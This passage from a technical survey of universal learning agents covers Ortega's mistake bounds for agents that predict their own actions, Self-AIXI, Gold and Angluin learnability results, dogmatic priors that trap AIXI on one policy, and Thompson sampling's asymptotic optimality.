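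The four functions from the first section provide an example. Suppose the target is D, which gives 1 only at 5, and the remaining candidates are A (always 0) with weight 8/9 and D with weight 1/9. Question 5 comes up repeatedly. An agent that samples its answers is wrong with probability 8/9 each time, until the world reveals the answer, which rules out A. The chances of error on the world's turns therefore add up to 8/9. Before that, the agent has an average of ρ/(1 - ρ) turns of its own. At ρ = 0.5 this is one turn, with 0.89 expected mistakes, and at ρ = 0.9 it is nine turns, with 8 expected mistakes.

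For the main theorem, Ortega takes Δ_i to be the relative entropy between the world's probabilities for the answer and the agent's. By dominance, the mixture's expected log loss on everything the world writes exceeds the world's own by at most

C = -ln(prior weight of the world).

The bound C covers predictions of both the questions and the revealed answers, so the relative entropies on the world's turns add up to at most C. Applying the transfer lemma gives Theorem 3: if ρ_i/(1 - ρ_i) is never more than r, the expected relative entropies on the agent's turns add up to at most r × C.

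Corollary 4 turns this into a limit on mistakes. If the targets are deterministic, the agent's expected number of wrong answers is at most r × C, by the same argument as for a Solomonoff predictor that samples its answers. If the targets are random, the expected number of turns on which the agent's probability for some set of answers is off by more than ε is at most r × C/(2ε²).

Corollary 5 applies the result to any computable function f, deterministic or random. There is a world in which f supplies the targets, every question comes up infinitely often, and the bound holds. In Ortega's construction, all the questions repeat on a computable schedule, a coin with a fixed ρ is flipped after each one, and the answer comes from f. The bound is then ρ/(1 - ρ) × C.

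For a world with a prior weight of 2^-100, C is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. If f is deterministic, the limits are as follows.

| Chance that the agent must answer (ρ) | ρ/(1 - ρ) | Limit on expected mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 624 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 6,862 |

Ortega argues that an agent couldn't meet such a bound just by memorising answers. If infinitely many different questions arrive, an agent that makes finitely many mistakes must answer all but finitely many of them correctly the first time it sees them. This is correct, but the ability to generalise comes from the mixture, and Solomonoff's predictor has it too. As with Solomonoff's bound, nothing indicates when the last mistake will occur.

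### What the constant measures

At ρ = 0.5, the limit of 69 is the same as for a Solomonoff predictor that samples its answers to a 100-bit function. But Solomonoff's limit, k ln 2, depends only on the length k of the function's program, while Ortega's C also depends on how the world generates questions, as does the bound for the single-string method.

In Corollary 5, describing the questions adds few bits, because a short program can cycle through a simple list of questions. But for a 100-bit function whose questions come from a distribution that needs 5,000 bits to describe, C is about 3,535, and the limit at ρ = 0.9 is about 31,800 mistakes instead of 624.

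This weakness comes from the choice of mixture. One could avoid it by combining the gate with operator induction, which takes the questions as given, because the transfer lemma holds for any Δ_i that the history determines. The relative entropies on the revealed answers would then add up to at most k ln 2, and those on the agent's own answers to at most ρ/(1 - ρ) × k ln 2, wherever the questions came from.

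In return, the wider mixture can capture how an instruction affects answers much later in a history. Its programs generate whole histories, which can contain instructions, rules and corrections as well as examples.

### Gates that break the bound

The bound fails if the agent can tell when it will have to answer, for example because a star appears before every such question. Like the policies that copy a demonstrator and then switch, some programs in the mixture match the world until a star appears and then answer differently. The agent never sees the correct answer after a star, so these programs never lose weight. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the agent keeps getting about one starred question in a million wrong, and over an unlimited run the expected number of mistakes is infinite. If the program with the change were shorter than the correct one, most of the agent's answers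 would be wrong.

In the theorem's notation, ρ_i is 1 after a star, so ρ_i/(1 - ρ_i) is infinite. A less reliable cue does less damage, and if the world reveals the answers to just 1% of the starred questions, the theorem holds with r = 99.

The bound also fails if the gate depends on the hidden answer. Suppose each answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent has to answer in the world's place whenever the answer would have been 1. The revealed answers are then all 0, so the agent becomes nearly certain that the answer is always 0. It predicts the revealed answers almost perfectly, but nearly all of its own answers are wrong, because it writes 0 where the world would have written 1.

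Recorded demonstrations rarely come with a suitable coin. The expert takes every action in the recording and the agent takes every action when it is used later, so even the date could serve as a star. Ortega and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when the expert had information that the recording leaves out. Once the agent departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows how the world would respond. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because that expert may have known something different. They leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

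When an expert is available during training, they propose *counterfactual teaching*. The agent predicts the expert's action and takes its own, then the expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. This supplies the missing answer on every turn, so the method needs no gate, but the expert has to be present throughout training.

Even with a suitable gate, Ortega's bound does not guarantee safety, as he acknowledges. Any of the 624 mistakes could be irreversible. The targets are also whatever the world would have written, so if that is harmful, the agent learns to write it too.

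### Reward as one pattern among many

In this theory, reward is one kind of observation alongside demonstrations, language and feedback, and the agent may ignore it. Maximising reward is one of the computable functions that Corollary 5 covers. A question can describe a finite decision problem, including its rewards and horizon, and f can return the plan with the highest expected reward. For other questions, f can apply other rules, such as respecting a hard safety constraint or choosing a polite reply.

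Ortega presents this as Corollary 6, in which each of finitely many rules governs its own class of questions. It adds little to Corollary 5, since a program that identifies a question's class and applies the matching rule is itself a computable function.

The agent can learn to maximise reward in this way only if the world sometimes supplies the reward-maximising answer, so something in the world must already be able to find it. AIXI doesn't need such answers, because it can improve by trying actions and observing the rewards, as in Hutter's painting example. Ortega's agent would instead reproduce whatever kind of search it had seen.

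Ortega therefore does not guarantee optimal return. His bound is on the number of mismatches with the targets, regardless of how much reward each one loses. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, a wrong first action forfeits all later reward, but it would count as a single mismatch.

The agent also doesn't seek out information. Ortega points out that some hypotheses differ only in how the world would respond to actions the agent hasn't yet taken, so only a well-chosen experiment can tell them apart. His agent samples its actions from the mixture, so it tries such an experiment only if a program with enough weight outputs the actions for it.

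The theory has no arbitrary horizon like AIXI's, but it still involves a similar choice. Whoever designs the interface decides how much to include in one action, which can be a single word or a long procedure that ends in a report.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent between these two positions. It predicts its own actions, as Ortega's agent does, but uses the predictions to earn reward.

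AIXI searches through all possible plans and repeats the search after every observation. Self-AIXI replaces most of this search with a model of itself. Like AIXI, it has a mixture over environments, but it also has a mixture over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the mixture over policies predicts.

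The action Self-AIXI chooses is, by its own estimate, at least as good as what the policy mixture would have done on average. Self-AIXI then updates the policy mixture on that choice, so its later estimates are based on slightly better behaviour. Through many such small improvements, the agent can learn to act well without a long search. Catt and colleagues prove that, in every environment in the class, the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value under the environment mixture tends to 0. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

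The proof requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be in the policy mixture, and Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes satisfy this. It also requires the agent to be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its predicted shortfall from the best behaviour isn't much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes.

A small example shows why something like this is necessary. Suppose asking a question gives a reward of -1, and using the reply gives a reward of 3. AIXI asks, because its plan includes using the reply. But Self-AIXI's policy mixture might give only a 20% chance that Self-AIXI would use the reply. The expected reward from asking is then 0.2 × 3 - 1 = -0.4, so it doesn't ask. It would use a reply if it had one, but it never gets one, so the policy mixture never learns this.

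Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes. The example casts some doubt on this, because it requires only a prior that gives little weight to policies that use replies.

### Whether an agent's own action can be evidence

Self-AIXI treats its own actions as evidence, but only about its policy. The separate mixtures keep those actions from affecting its beliefs about the environment, so it would stay undecided between the two boxes.

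*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on Self-AIXI and removes this separation. Its agents use a single mixture over *universes*, each containing both the environment and the agent. An agent's own action can then be evidence about everything else, including what other agents will do.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that maximises reward and treats its choice as an intervention will defect, since its choice has no effect on the other copy. Causal decision theory recommends this, and Ortega's update rule follows the same reasoning. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same way, so it cooperates, as evidential decision theory recommends.

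The box example doesn't settle this disagreement. The learner goes wrong because both of its hypotheses describe someone who knows where the prize is, and the learner doesn't. If they correctly described the learner as choosing at random, its choice would have probability 1/2 wherever the prize was, and ordinary Bayes' rule would leave the weights unchanged. The convergence result for embedded agents assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the true universe correctly, including the agent, and neither hypothesis in the example does.

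An imitator's hypotheses mostly describe other people, who often know things the imitator doesn't. Ortega's rule is therefore safer for imitation, but it discards real evidence when the world contains copies of the agent.

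## Whether the answers determine the function

By Solomonoff's standard, a learner that can answer any question about f has learned f. The mistake bound guarantees less, because it covers only the questions actually asked. In the example with four functions, a learner that was never asked question 5 would have made no mistakes while giving probability 8/9 to the wrong function. The other three constructions aren't guaranteed to find f either.

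### What finitely many answers leave open

For any input x missing from a finite list of f's answers, the program "give a different answer at x, and otherwise run f" fits the whole list but computes a different function. There is one such program for every missing input, so infinitely many functions fit any finite list of answers. Like the policies that copy a demonstrator and then switch, each of these programs keeps its weight relative to f until someone asks about its input.

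The rival function need not look contrived. In *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) imagine a black box that prints bits. An observer who sees that the output so far matches the binary digits of pi may guess that the box computes pi, but it could be computing the fraction 47,627,751/15,160,384, which begins with the same digits.

More answers rule out more rival functions, but the learner can't tell when none are left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and assumes that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up. This method always settles on the right answer. Yet if all ravens are black, the evidence never proves it (in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls"). The hypothesis is *refutable*, because if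 it is false, some finite set of observations will show that, but it isn't *verifiable*, because no finite set can show that it is true.

*Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives a theorem by Lindner on when a learner can announce that it has finished. A function f is an *accumulation point* of a class if, for every n, some other function in the class gives the same answers as f from 0 to n. A learner that must announce its final hypothesis can't succeed on every function in a class that contains an accumulation point. Every computable function is an accumulation point of the class of all computable functions, so a learner for that class can't determine from the answers that it has made its last mistake.

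### Identification in the limit

In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a goal that doesn't require the learner to announce when it has found f. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)), with every input eventually appearing, and names a program after each pair. It *identifies f in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the same program and that program computes f. It identifies a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class.

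Some large classes are easy to identify. Suppose an algorithm can list programs for all the functions in the class, and every program on the list always halts. The learner names the first program on the list that fits the answers so far. Any wrong program ahead of the first correct one gives a wrong answer on some input, and is ruled out when that input eventually comes up. As Bienvenu and colleagues point out, this works for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose maximum number of repetitions is set before they start.

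Gold also proved that no algorithm identifies every total computable function in the limit from inputs and outputs alone. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) restates this result.

For any algorithm L, the proof builds a function that L fails to identify. Suppose L could identify every total computable function. Any finite list of answers can continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever. These continuations give two different computable functions, so L can't settle on the same program for both. On at least one of them, L must eventually drop its current program. The proof runs L on both continuations side by side until that happens, keeps the answers up to that point, and repeats. The answers collected this way form a total function, which is computable because L is an algorithm. But L switches programs infinitely often on this function, so L doesn't identify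 it.

A looser criterion lets the learner keep switching programs, as long as all of them are correct from some point on. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) treats this "behaviorally correct" criterion and Gold's stricter one as the two most basic in the field. Zeugmann and Zilles show that the looser criterion allows an algorithm to learn more classes, but still not all computable functions. Their counterexample combines the functions that are 0 from some point on with the *self-describing* functions, for which f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. An algorithm can learn either class alone, but no algorithm can learn both together, even by the looser criterion.

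The complete set of answers determines f, so the obstacle to learning it is computation. A learner that could solve the halting problem would find f by always naming the shortest program that fits the answers so far, with ties broken alphabetically. Only finitely many programs are as short as the shortest correct one, and each wrong program among them either gives a wrong answer or runs forever on some input. Once all those inputs have come up, the learner names a correct program and never changes it. No algorithm can follow this rule, because it can't always distinguish a program that runs forever from a slow one. In a universal mixture of deterministic functions, which no algorithm can compute either, the weight on programs for f tends to 1 because the answers rule out wrong programs in the same way.

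### Where naming a program and predicting come apart

For algorithms, naming the right program can even be easier than predicting. The first answer of a self-describing function, f(0), encodes a program that computes the function. But results that Zeugmann and Zilles report imply that if an algorithm must return a forecast whatever data it receives, it cannot eventually predict every value of every such function. Running the program encoded in f(0) would work for self-describing functions, but on other data that program might never halt.

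With random targets, the usual difficulty is that the answers determine the target but no algorithm can always identify it. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads with probability p, and some program can compute p to any accuracy. Counting heads gives better and better forecasts, but Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle on a program for the exact value of p for every such coin. An algorithm can do it if p is always a ratio of whole numbers, because it can list all the candidates.

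Even an infinite record of outputs isn't enough to identify some random sources. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a machine that tosses a coin once, then either prints 0s forever or behaves exactly like another machine, M. If it behaves like M, nothing in its output distinguishes it from M. A forecaster doesn't need to tell them apart, because after the first 1 appears, the two machines give the same probabilities for everything that follows.

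### Questions that the learner chooses

Gold's learner has to wait for the informative inputs. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that can ask a teacher about an unknown yes-or-no function f. In a *membership query*, the learner picks an input x and the teacher gives f(x). In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms that the rule equals f or returns a *counterexample*, an input on which the two differ. The learner must stop after finitely many queries and output f exactly. Unlike Gold's learner, it can use an equivalence query to confirm that its rule is correct.

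Counterexamples are closely related to prediction mistakes, a connection that Angluin credits to Littlestone. Any deterministic predictor can make equivalence queries by proposing, as its rule, the answers it would currently give to every possible question. A counterexample is then a question the predictor would have answered wrongly. The mistake bound holds for any choice of questions, so the universal mixture would reach f after at most K(f) counterexamples, provided someone could find its remaining errors.

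Such a teacher is hard to find. Angluin concedes that a human expert may be unable to answer equivalence queries, and suggests testing the rule on random inputs instead. A rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 random tests. Random testing catches common errors, but it will almost certainly miss an error on a single input among millions.

With both membership and equivalence queries, a learner can quickly identify any function in some large classes. Angluin proved this for *monotone DNF formulas*, which are true when all the features on at least one of several lists are present, as in "fever and rash, or chest pain". If there are n possible features and m lists, the learner needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries.

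The learner starts with the rule "always no". Any counterexample is a case where f outputs yes and the current rule outputs no. The learner removes the features of that case one at a time, each time asking whether f still outputs yes, and puts a feature back if the answer changes to no. The remaining features form one of the lists in f. The learner adds this list to its rule, proposes the new rule, and repeats.

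For 40 features and 21 lists, this takes at most 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries. But Angluin proves that if the teacher replies only "yes" or "no" to a proposed rule, without giving a counterexample, any learner that can identify all rules of this size needs at least 1,048,575 queries in the worst case.

### A hidden point among a million inputs

Now let f be 1 at a single 20-bit input and 0 at the other 1,048,575. The learner knows this, but not which input gives 1.

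A predictor that always says 0 is wrong on about one random question in a million. It has a 99% chance of answering 10,000 random questions without a mistake. If it learns from corrections, it makes at most one mistake even over an unlimited run, because the first correction reveals the point.

Finding the point on purpose is much harder. Each membership query that returns 0 rules out one input but doesn't show which of the others to try next. If every input is equally likely, the search takes about 524,000 queries on average. The learner needs 20 bits of information, and the first reply provides only 0.00002 bits on average. In the worst case the search takes 1,048,575 queries, and Angluin proves that equivalence queries don't lower this number if the learner may propose only rules from the class, each of which has a 1 at exactly one input.

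If the learner may propose any rule, one query is enough, because it can propose "always 0" and the only possible counterexample is the hidden point.

| What the learner does | Cost of finding the hidden point |
|---|---|
| Predicts each answer and then sees it | At most 1 mistake, whenever the point comes up |
| Asks about one input at a time | About 524,000 queries on average |
| Watches random questions until the answer is 1 | About 1,049,000 questions on average |
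| Proposes "always 0" and receives a counterexample | 1 query |

A learner can therefore make few mistakes and still need many queries to identify the function. Nearly all the answers here are 0, so they are easy to predict but give almost no evidence about which function is f. If f is 1 only for the combination that opens a safe, predicting 0 for every combination is nearly always right but doesn't help find the one that works.

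If a few yes-or-no membership queries always suffice to identify a function in some class, a good predictor for that class also makes few mistakes. Identifying one of N functions takes at least log2 N queries in the worst case, because each answer gives at most one bit of information. A predictor makes at most log2 N mistakes if it always predicts the answer given by most of the functions consistent with the earlier answers.

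### What running times and visible steps add

Even a complete set of answers doesn't reveal how the target computes them, because many programs compute the same function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that for some possible arrangements of mental modules, no amount of evidence about stimuli and responses could show which arrangement is the real one. Other evidence might, such as finding one patient who understands spoken words but not written ones and another with the opposite problem.

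Papazov and Flammarion ask what extra evidence would help a learner identify f itself. They point out that people rarely learn a skill from inputs and outputs alone, since a teacher usually shows the steps in between.

Papazov and Flammarion start from the fact that Gold's negative result depends on programs that may never halt. This problem disappears if f is known to be computable within a certain type of time limit. For example, f may be known to be computable in polynomial time, meaning that some program computes it in at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. The constant and the power can be unknown. The learner runs the first C programs on every input seen so far, stops each run after C × (input length)^C steps, and raises C until some program gives all the right answers in time. It then outputs the first such program. Papazov and Flammarion prove that this kind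 of search identifies every function in the class from input-output pairs alone. The same holds for exponential time and for any other time limit of a known, computable form.

Most functions of practical interest are in one of these classes, so Gold's theorem is less discouraging than it first appears. However, the search is impractically slow, because the number of machines to try grows faster than exponentially with the size of the machine the learner is looking for.

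A learner that doesn't know any time limit can instead measure how long each answer takes, as in Papazov and Flammarion's example of a robot that types inputs into a terminal and times the answers. A rough upper limit on the number of steps, correct up to an unknown constant factor, is enough to identify every computable function, including functions that have no value on some inputs. They prove this for Turing machines, but for other physical devices they have to assume that a Turing machine can simulate the device without slowing down too much.

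The learner could also see the intermediate steps. For a Turing machine, this means seeing each symbol the machine reads, what it writes and where it moves next, but not its internal state. The problem then reduces to identifying a finite-state machine from its inputs (the symbols read) and its outputs (the symbols written and the moves).

A clock already makes identification possible, but visible steps give the learner a better way to search. Instead of trying every program, it can look for moments when the machine seems to be in the same state and merge them. Papazov and Flammarion give a fast merging algorithm and prove that every total computable function has some Turing machine from which the algorithm can learn it using a polynomial number of examples. This result assumes a helpful teacher who computes f in a way that is easy to follow, and the algorithm fails on some other machines.

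A learner that can see a machine's steps still can't tell when it has seen enough data. Take any program T, and build two machines that each simulate T for as many steps as their own input is long. If T has halted by then, one machine outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Otherwise, both stop in the same way. If T halts after a billion steps, the two machines behave identically, step by step, on every input shorter than a billion symbols. If we could compute from a machine's description how much data a learner needs to identify it, we could use that number to decide whether T ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Papazov and Flammarion therefore conclude that there is no computable limit on the amount of data needed, even for machines that run in linear time.

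They add that it may be unfair to blame the learner for this. In this case, one sufficiently long input is enough to determine the function, so the learner doesn't need many examples. They leave open whether a fast algorithm could always learn from a few examples if their length didn't count.

### Which tasks need identification

The hidden-point function shows how much each of the four learners has to know. Solomonoff's predictor can keep predicting 0 without ever finding the point, and it makes at most one mistake if the point comes up.

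If AIXI earns a reward for each correct answer to a random question, it also does well by answering 0. If the only reward comes from opening the safe, it has to search for the combination, and a mixture that gives every combination equal weight can't shorten the search.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids the mistake but has to ask the demonstrator far more often. Suppose it starts with one policy for each possible hidden point, all with equal weight, and α is small enough to keep them all. As in Christiano's hard case, one policy disagrees with all the others on each new input, so the demonstrator has to answer every new input until the hidden point appears. Still, the imitator doesn't need to identify f. If only 1,000 different inputs come up, it asks at most 1,000 times and may never find the hidden point.

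Ortega's agent also answers 0 almost every time, but it may be wrong at the hidden point more than once, because it learns the answer there only when the gate lets the world supply it.

Imitation can also be easier than identification when more than one output is acceptable. Papazov and Flammarion cite a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan on learners that see only valid sentences of an unknown language. Under broad conditions, such a learner can eventually produce new valid sentences without identifying the language.

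All these successes concern inputs that occur and whose answers the learner has some chance of seeing. If an imitator must also be right on inputs that nobody has tested, Gold's kind of identification isn't enough, because Gold assumed that every input eventually appears. Papazov and Flammarion require the learner to match f only on inputs that can appear. Clocks and time limits don't help with untested inputs, because changing f at one such input hardly increases the time needed to compute it.

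The answers at tested inputs can determine the answers at untested ones only if the class of candidate functions is narrow enough. With only four candidates, three answers were enough to identify D and so determine the other five answers. A universal mixture contains every program, so it never excludes all the alternatives at an untested input. It only assigns them probabilities, which favour functions with shorter programs, whether or not f is one of them.

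## Whether the choice of universal machine matters

For an untested input, a universal mixture can only give more weight to functions with shorter programs, and the universal machine determines which functions those are. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so a mixture based on Python assigns a higher probability to another zero than to a one. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the program that switches to ones is shorter, so the mixture assigns a higher probability to a one.

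The same thing can happen with the four functions. Suppose another machine reverses their program lengths, so that D has the 1-bit program and A the 4-bit one. After the answers to questions 0, 2, 4 and 1, only A and D remain possible on either machine. At question 5, the answer 0 has probability 8/9 under the original machine, while the answer 1 has probability 8/9 under the reversed one.

### What a change of machine costs a predictor

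Suppose the learner uses machine U, but f has a short program p on another machine, V. Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V. If the interpreter takes c bits, then the interpreter followed by p is a program for f on U, so

K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + c.

This is the *invariance theorem*. The same interpreter works for every f, so its length c doesn't depend on f, and the mistake bound rises by at most c. If f takes 100 bits on V and the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the bound is 1,100 mistakes instead of 100.

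A similar bound holds for any data, even if no program generated them. Every program on V has a counterpart on U with 2^-c times its weight, so U's mixture assigns the data at least 2^-c times the probability V's mixture does. The total log loss of U's mixture is therefore at most c bits higher than that of V's.

A learner can lose the full 1,000. Let the questions be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider a machine that starts by counting the leading ones in its program. If it reads a 0 after n - 1 ones, it computes the function that is 1 at question n and 0 everywhere else. If it reads 1,000 ones, it runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine. This machine is universal, and the string of 1,000 ones serves as the interpreter for the ordinary machine.

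Now let f be "always 0". At question 1, the program 0 has weight 1/2 and all the others together have less, so the learner answers 1 and is wrong. At question 2, the program 10 has more than half of the remaining weight, so the learner is wrong again. This continues for 1,000 questions in a row, even though f is one of the simplest functions.

Making 1,000 mistakes hardly matters over an unlimited run, but it means getting every question wrong if there are only 1,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even on terrible machines, but that the machine-dependent constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine. Mixtures based on different machines also come to agree as data accumulate, though Neth argues that computable approximations to them need not.

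### A prior that keeps AIXI on one policy

AIXI has no such theorem. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, however poor. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure a policy by its *value*, a weighted average of its expected future rewards that gives later rewards less weight.

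1. Pick any computable policy π, a small number ε, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ over environments.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first action that π wouldn't take, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Use the new mixture ξ' = ½ν + ½εξ. It is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them at 1 to ε. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing under ν and at most the maximum reward under ξ. The value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI follows π as long as π has a value above ε.

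Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a small ε, AIXI follows π and earns an average of 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of following π correctly, but never finds out what it would earn by deviating.

Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with an interpreter of only about -log2 ε bits, or 7 bits if ε is 0.01. A 7-bit change would cause a predictor to make at most about seven more mistakes, but it can make AIXI lose two-thirds of its reward forever.

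This makes it hard to exclude dogmatic priors by requiring short interpreters. The interpreter in the other direction is also fairly short if π is simple, as with "do nothing". Someone would also have to choose a reference machine for such a requirement. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting universal machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the weights he was looking for do not exist.

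If the agent lives for only m cycles, the choice of universal machine can make all policies equally good. Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's m actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all programs, the percepts do not depend on the actions. This machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, so a predictor with only m questions would have no useful guarantee on this machine either.

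A dogmatic prior works by making the agent expect a loss it can't recover from if it departs from a particular policy. This doesn't affect an agent that cares only about the next reward, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it looks only one step ahead. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally in a class of environments where it can always return to any situation, provided its horizon grows without limit.

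### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal* on any universal machine, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense, so the result is no reason to prefer AIXI.

To prove that any policy π is Pareto optimal, suppose that a rival policy beats it in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. Another environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival does worse than π there. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Even an agent that deliberately answers every question wrongly is Pareto optimal, since some environment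 rewards wrong answers.

Hutter also proved that the universal mixture is Pareto optimal for passive prediction. This is weak support too, because any computable forecaster is optimal for a source whose probabilities match its forecasts. But the mixture also has a mistake bound, and AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

AIXI still earns the highest average reward when the average is weighted by its own prior. *From AGI to ASI* describes this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and says it is the basis of the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of machine intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one universal machine can score close to the minimum when the score is defined using another, and that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

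### An agent that never asks

A dogmatic prior can also stop an agent from learning a function. Suppose that in each round the environment secretly picks one of the four functions, using the original weights. The agent may ask the function one question of its choice, and then earns a reward of 1 if it correctly answers a randomly drawn question. As calculated earlier, the agent is right 95/120 of the time (about 79%) if it doesn't ask and 111/120 of the time (92.5%) if it asks question 1.

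Now suppose the agent considers two environments, one in which asking is safe and one in which the first query makes every later reward 0. If this threat has probability q, the expected reward from asking is (1 - q) × 111/120 per round. This exceeds 95/120 only if q is below 16/111, or about 14%. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of rounds left, because the possible loss and the possible gain both grow in proportion to it.

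The universal machine sets q through the lengths of the two programs.

| Extra bits in the threat's program | Probability of the threat | Expected accuracy if the agent asks | Expected accuracy if it never asks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 46% | 79% | Never asks |
| 2 | 1/5 | 74% | 79% | Never asks |
| 3 | 1/9 | 82% | 79% | Asks |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 92.5% | 79% | Asks |

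If asking is in fact safe, an agent with a 3-bit difference learns this in the first round and is right 92.5% of the time from then on, while an agent with a 2-bit difference stays at 79% forever. Both environments predict the same observations and rewards until the agent asks, so experience without asking never changes q.

The threatened loss has to be permanent to have this effect. If an agent with q = 1/2 would lose only the current round's reward by making a query, it would test the threat whenever it had at least six rounds left.

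### Why AIXI stops exploring on any machine

These examples use machines chosen to cause trouble, but a sensible choice would not guarantee optimal behaviour. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to any prior fixed in advance. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI's average shortfall from optimal behaviour would tend to 0 in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

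In an environment from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent that stops exploring can miss a higher reward. The action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, except that after a certain time, a long enough run of downs makes every further down give 1. An agent that has stopped trying long runs of downs by then observes exactly what it would if down always gave 0, so it earns 1/2 per step forever.

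An agent that never stops making long runs of exploration has the opposite problem, because it keeps losing reward on them even where there is nothing to find. Lattimore and Hutter use this dilemma to prove that, for any computable way of discounting rewards, no deterministic agent eventually becomes optimal and stays optimal in every computable environment.

Whether AIXI is wrong to stop experimenting depends on the standard. By its own prior weights, further experiments would gain less expected reward than they lose, and *From AGI to ASI* describes it as natural for AIXI to stop once it is sufficiently certain. The other standard, which is more demanding in the long run, is to do well eventually in each environment, whatever the prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that a policy that eventually stays within ε of the best value in every environment of a class also does so under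 the mixture of those environments. The converse fails, because under the dogmatic prior AIXI is optimal for the mixture but does badly in some environments.

### Thompson sampling

Researchers have designed agents to meet the second standard, *asymptotic optimality*. It concerns the gap between the best possible value from the agent's current situation and the value of what the agent will actually do. Its several versions differ in how the gap must shrink.

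| Version | Requirement in every environment of the class | An agent that meets it | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap tends to 0 with probability 1 | Inq | Stays bounded |
| Weak | The average gap so far tends to 0 with probability 1 | BayesExp | Grows more slowly than time |
| In mean | The expected gap tends to 0 | Thompson sampling | None |

*Thompson sampling*, the simplest of these agents, works like Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule, with the best policy for each environment as its expert. It samples a policy, follows it for one planning period, long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted reward, and then samples again. Ortega and Braun proved convergence only for finitely many environments. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved optimality in mean for any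 countable class that contains the true environment, including the class of all computable environments.

The proof relies on the agent regularly trying the best policy of each environment that still has substantial weight. If an environment's prediction of what its policy would achieve is wrong, the evidence counts against that environment. Eventually, nearly all the weight is on environments whose best policies are also nearly best in the true environment.

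In the example with the threat, this agent does ask. If the two environments are equally likely, it picks the safe environment after two planning periods on average. If the threat is real, it then loses everything. Its expected accuracy by its own weights is about 46%, compared with 79% if it never asked.

The guarantee also gives no rate of convergence, and a bad choice of machine can delay convergence for a very long time. If the program for the safe environment is 20 bits longer than the program for the threat, a Thompson sampling agent needs about a million planning periods to pick the safe environment. A c-bit disadvantage that would cause a predictor to make at most c mistakes can delay Thompson sampling by about 2^c planning periods and stop AIXI from ever asking a question.

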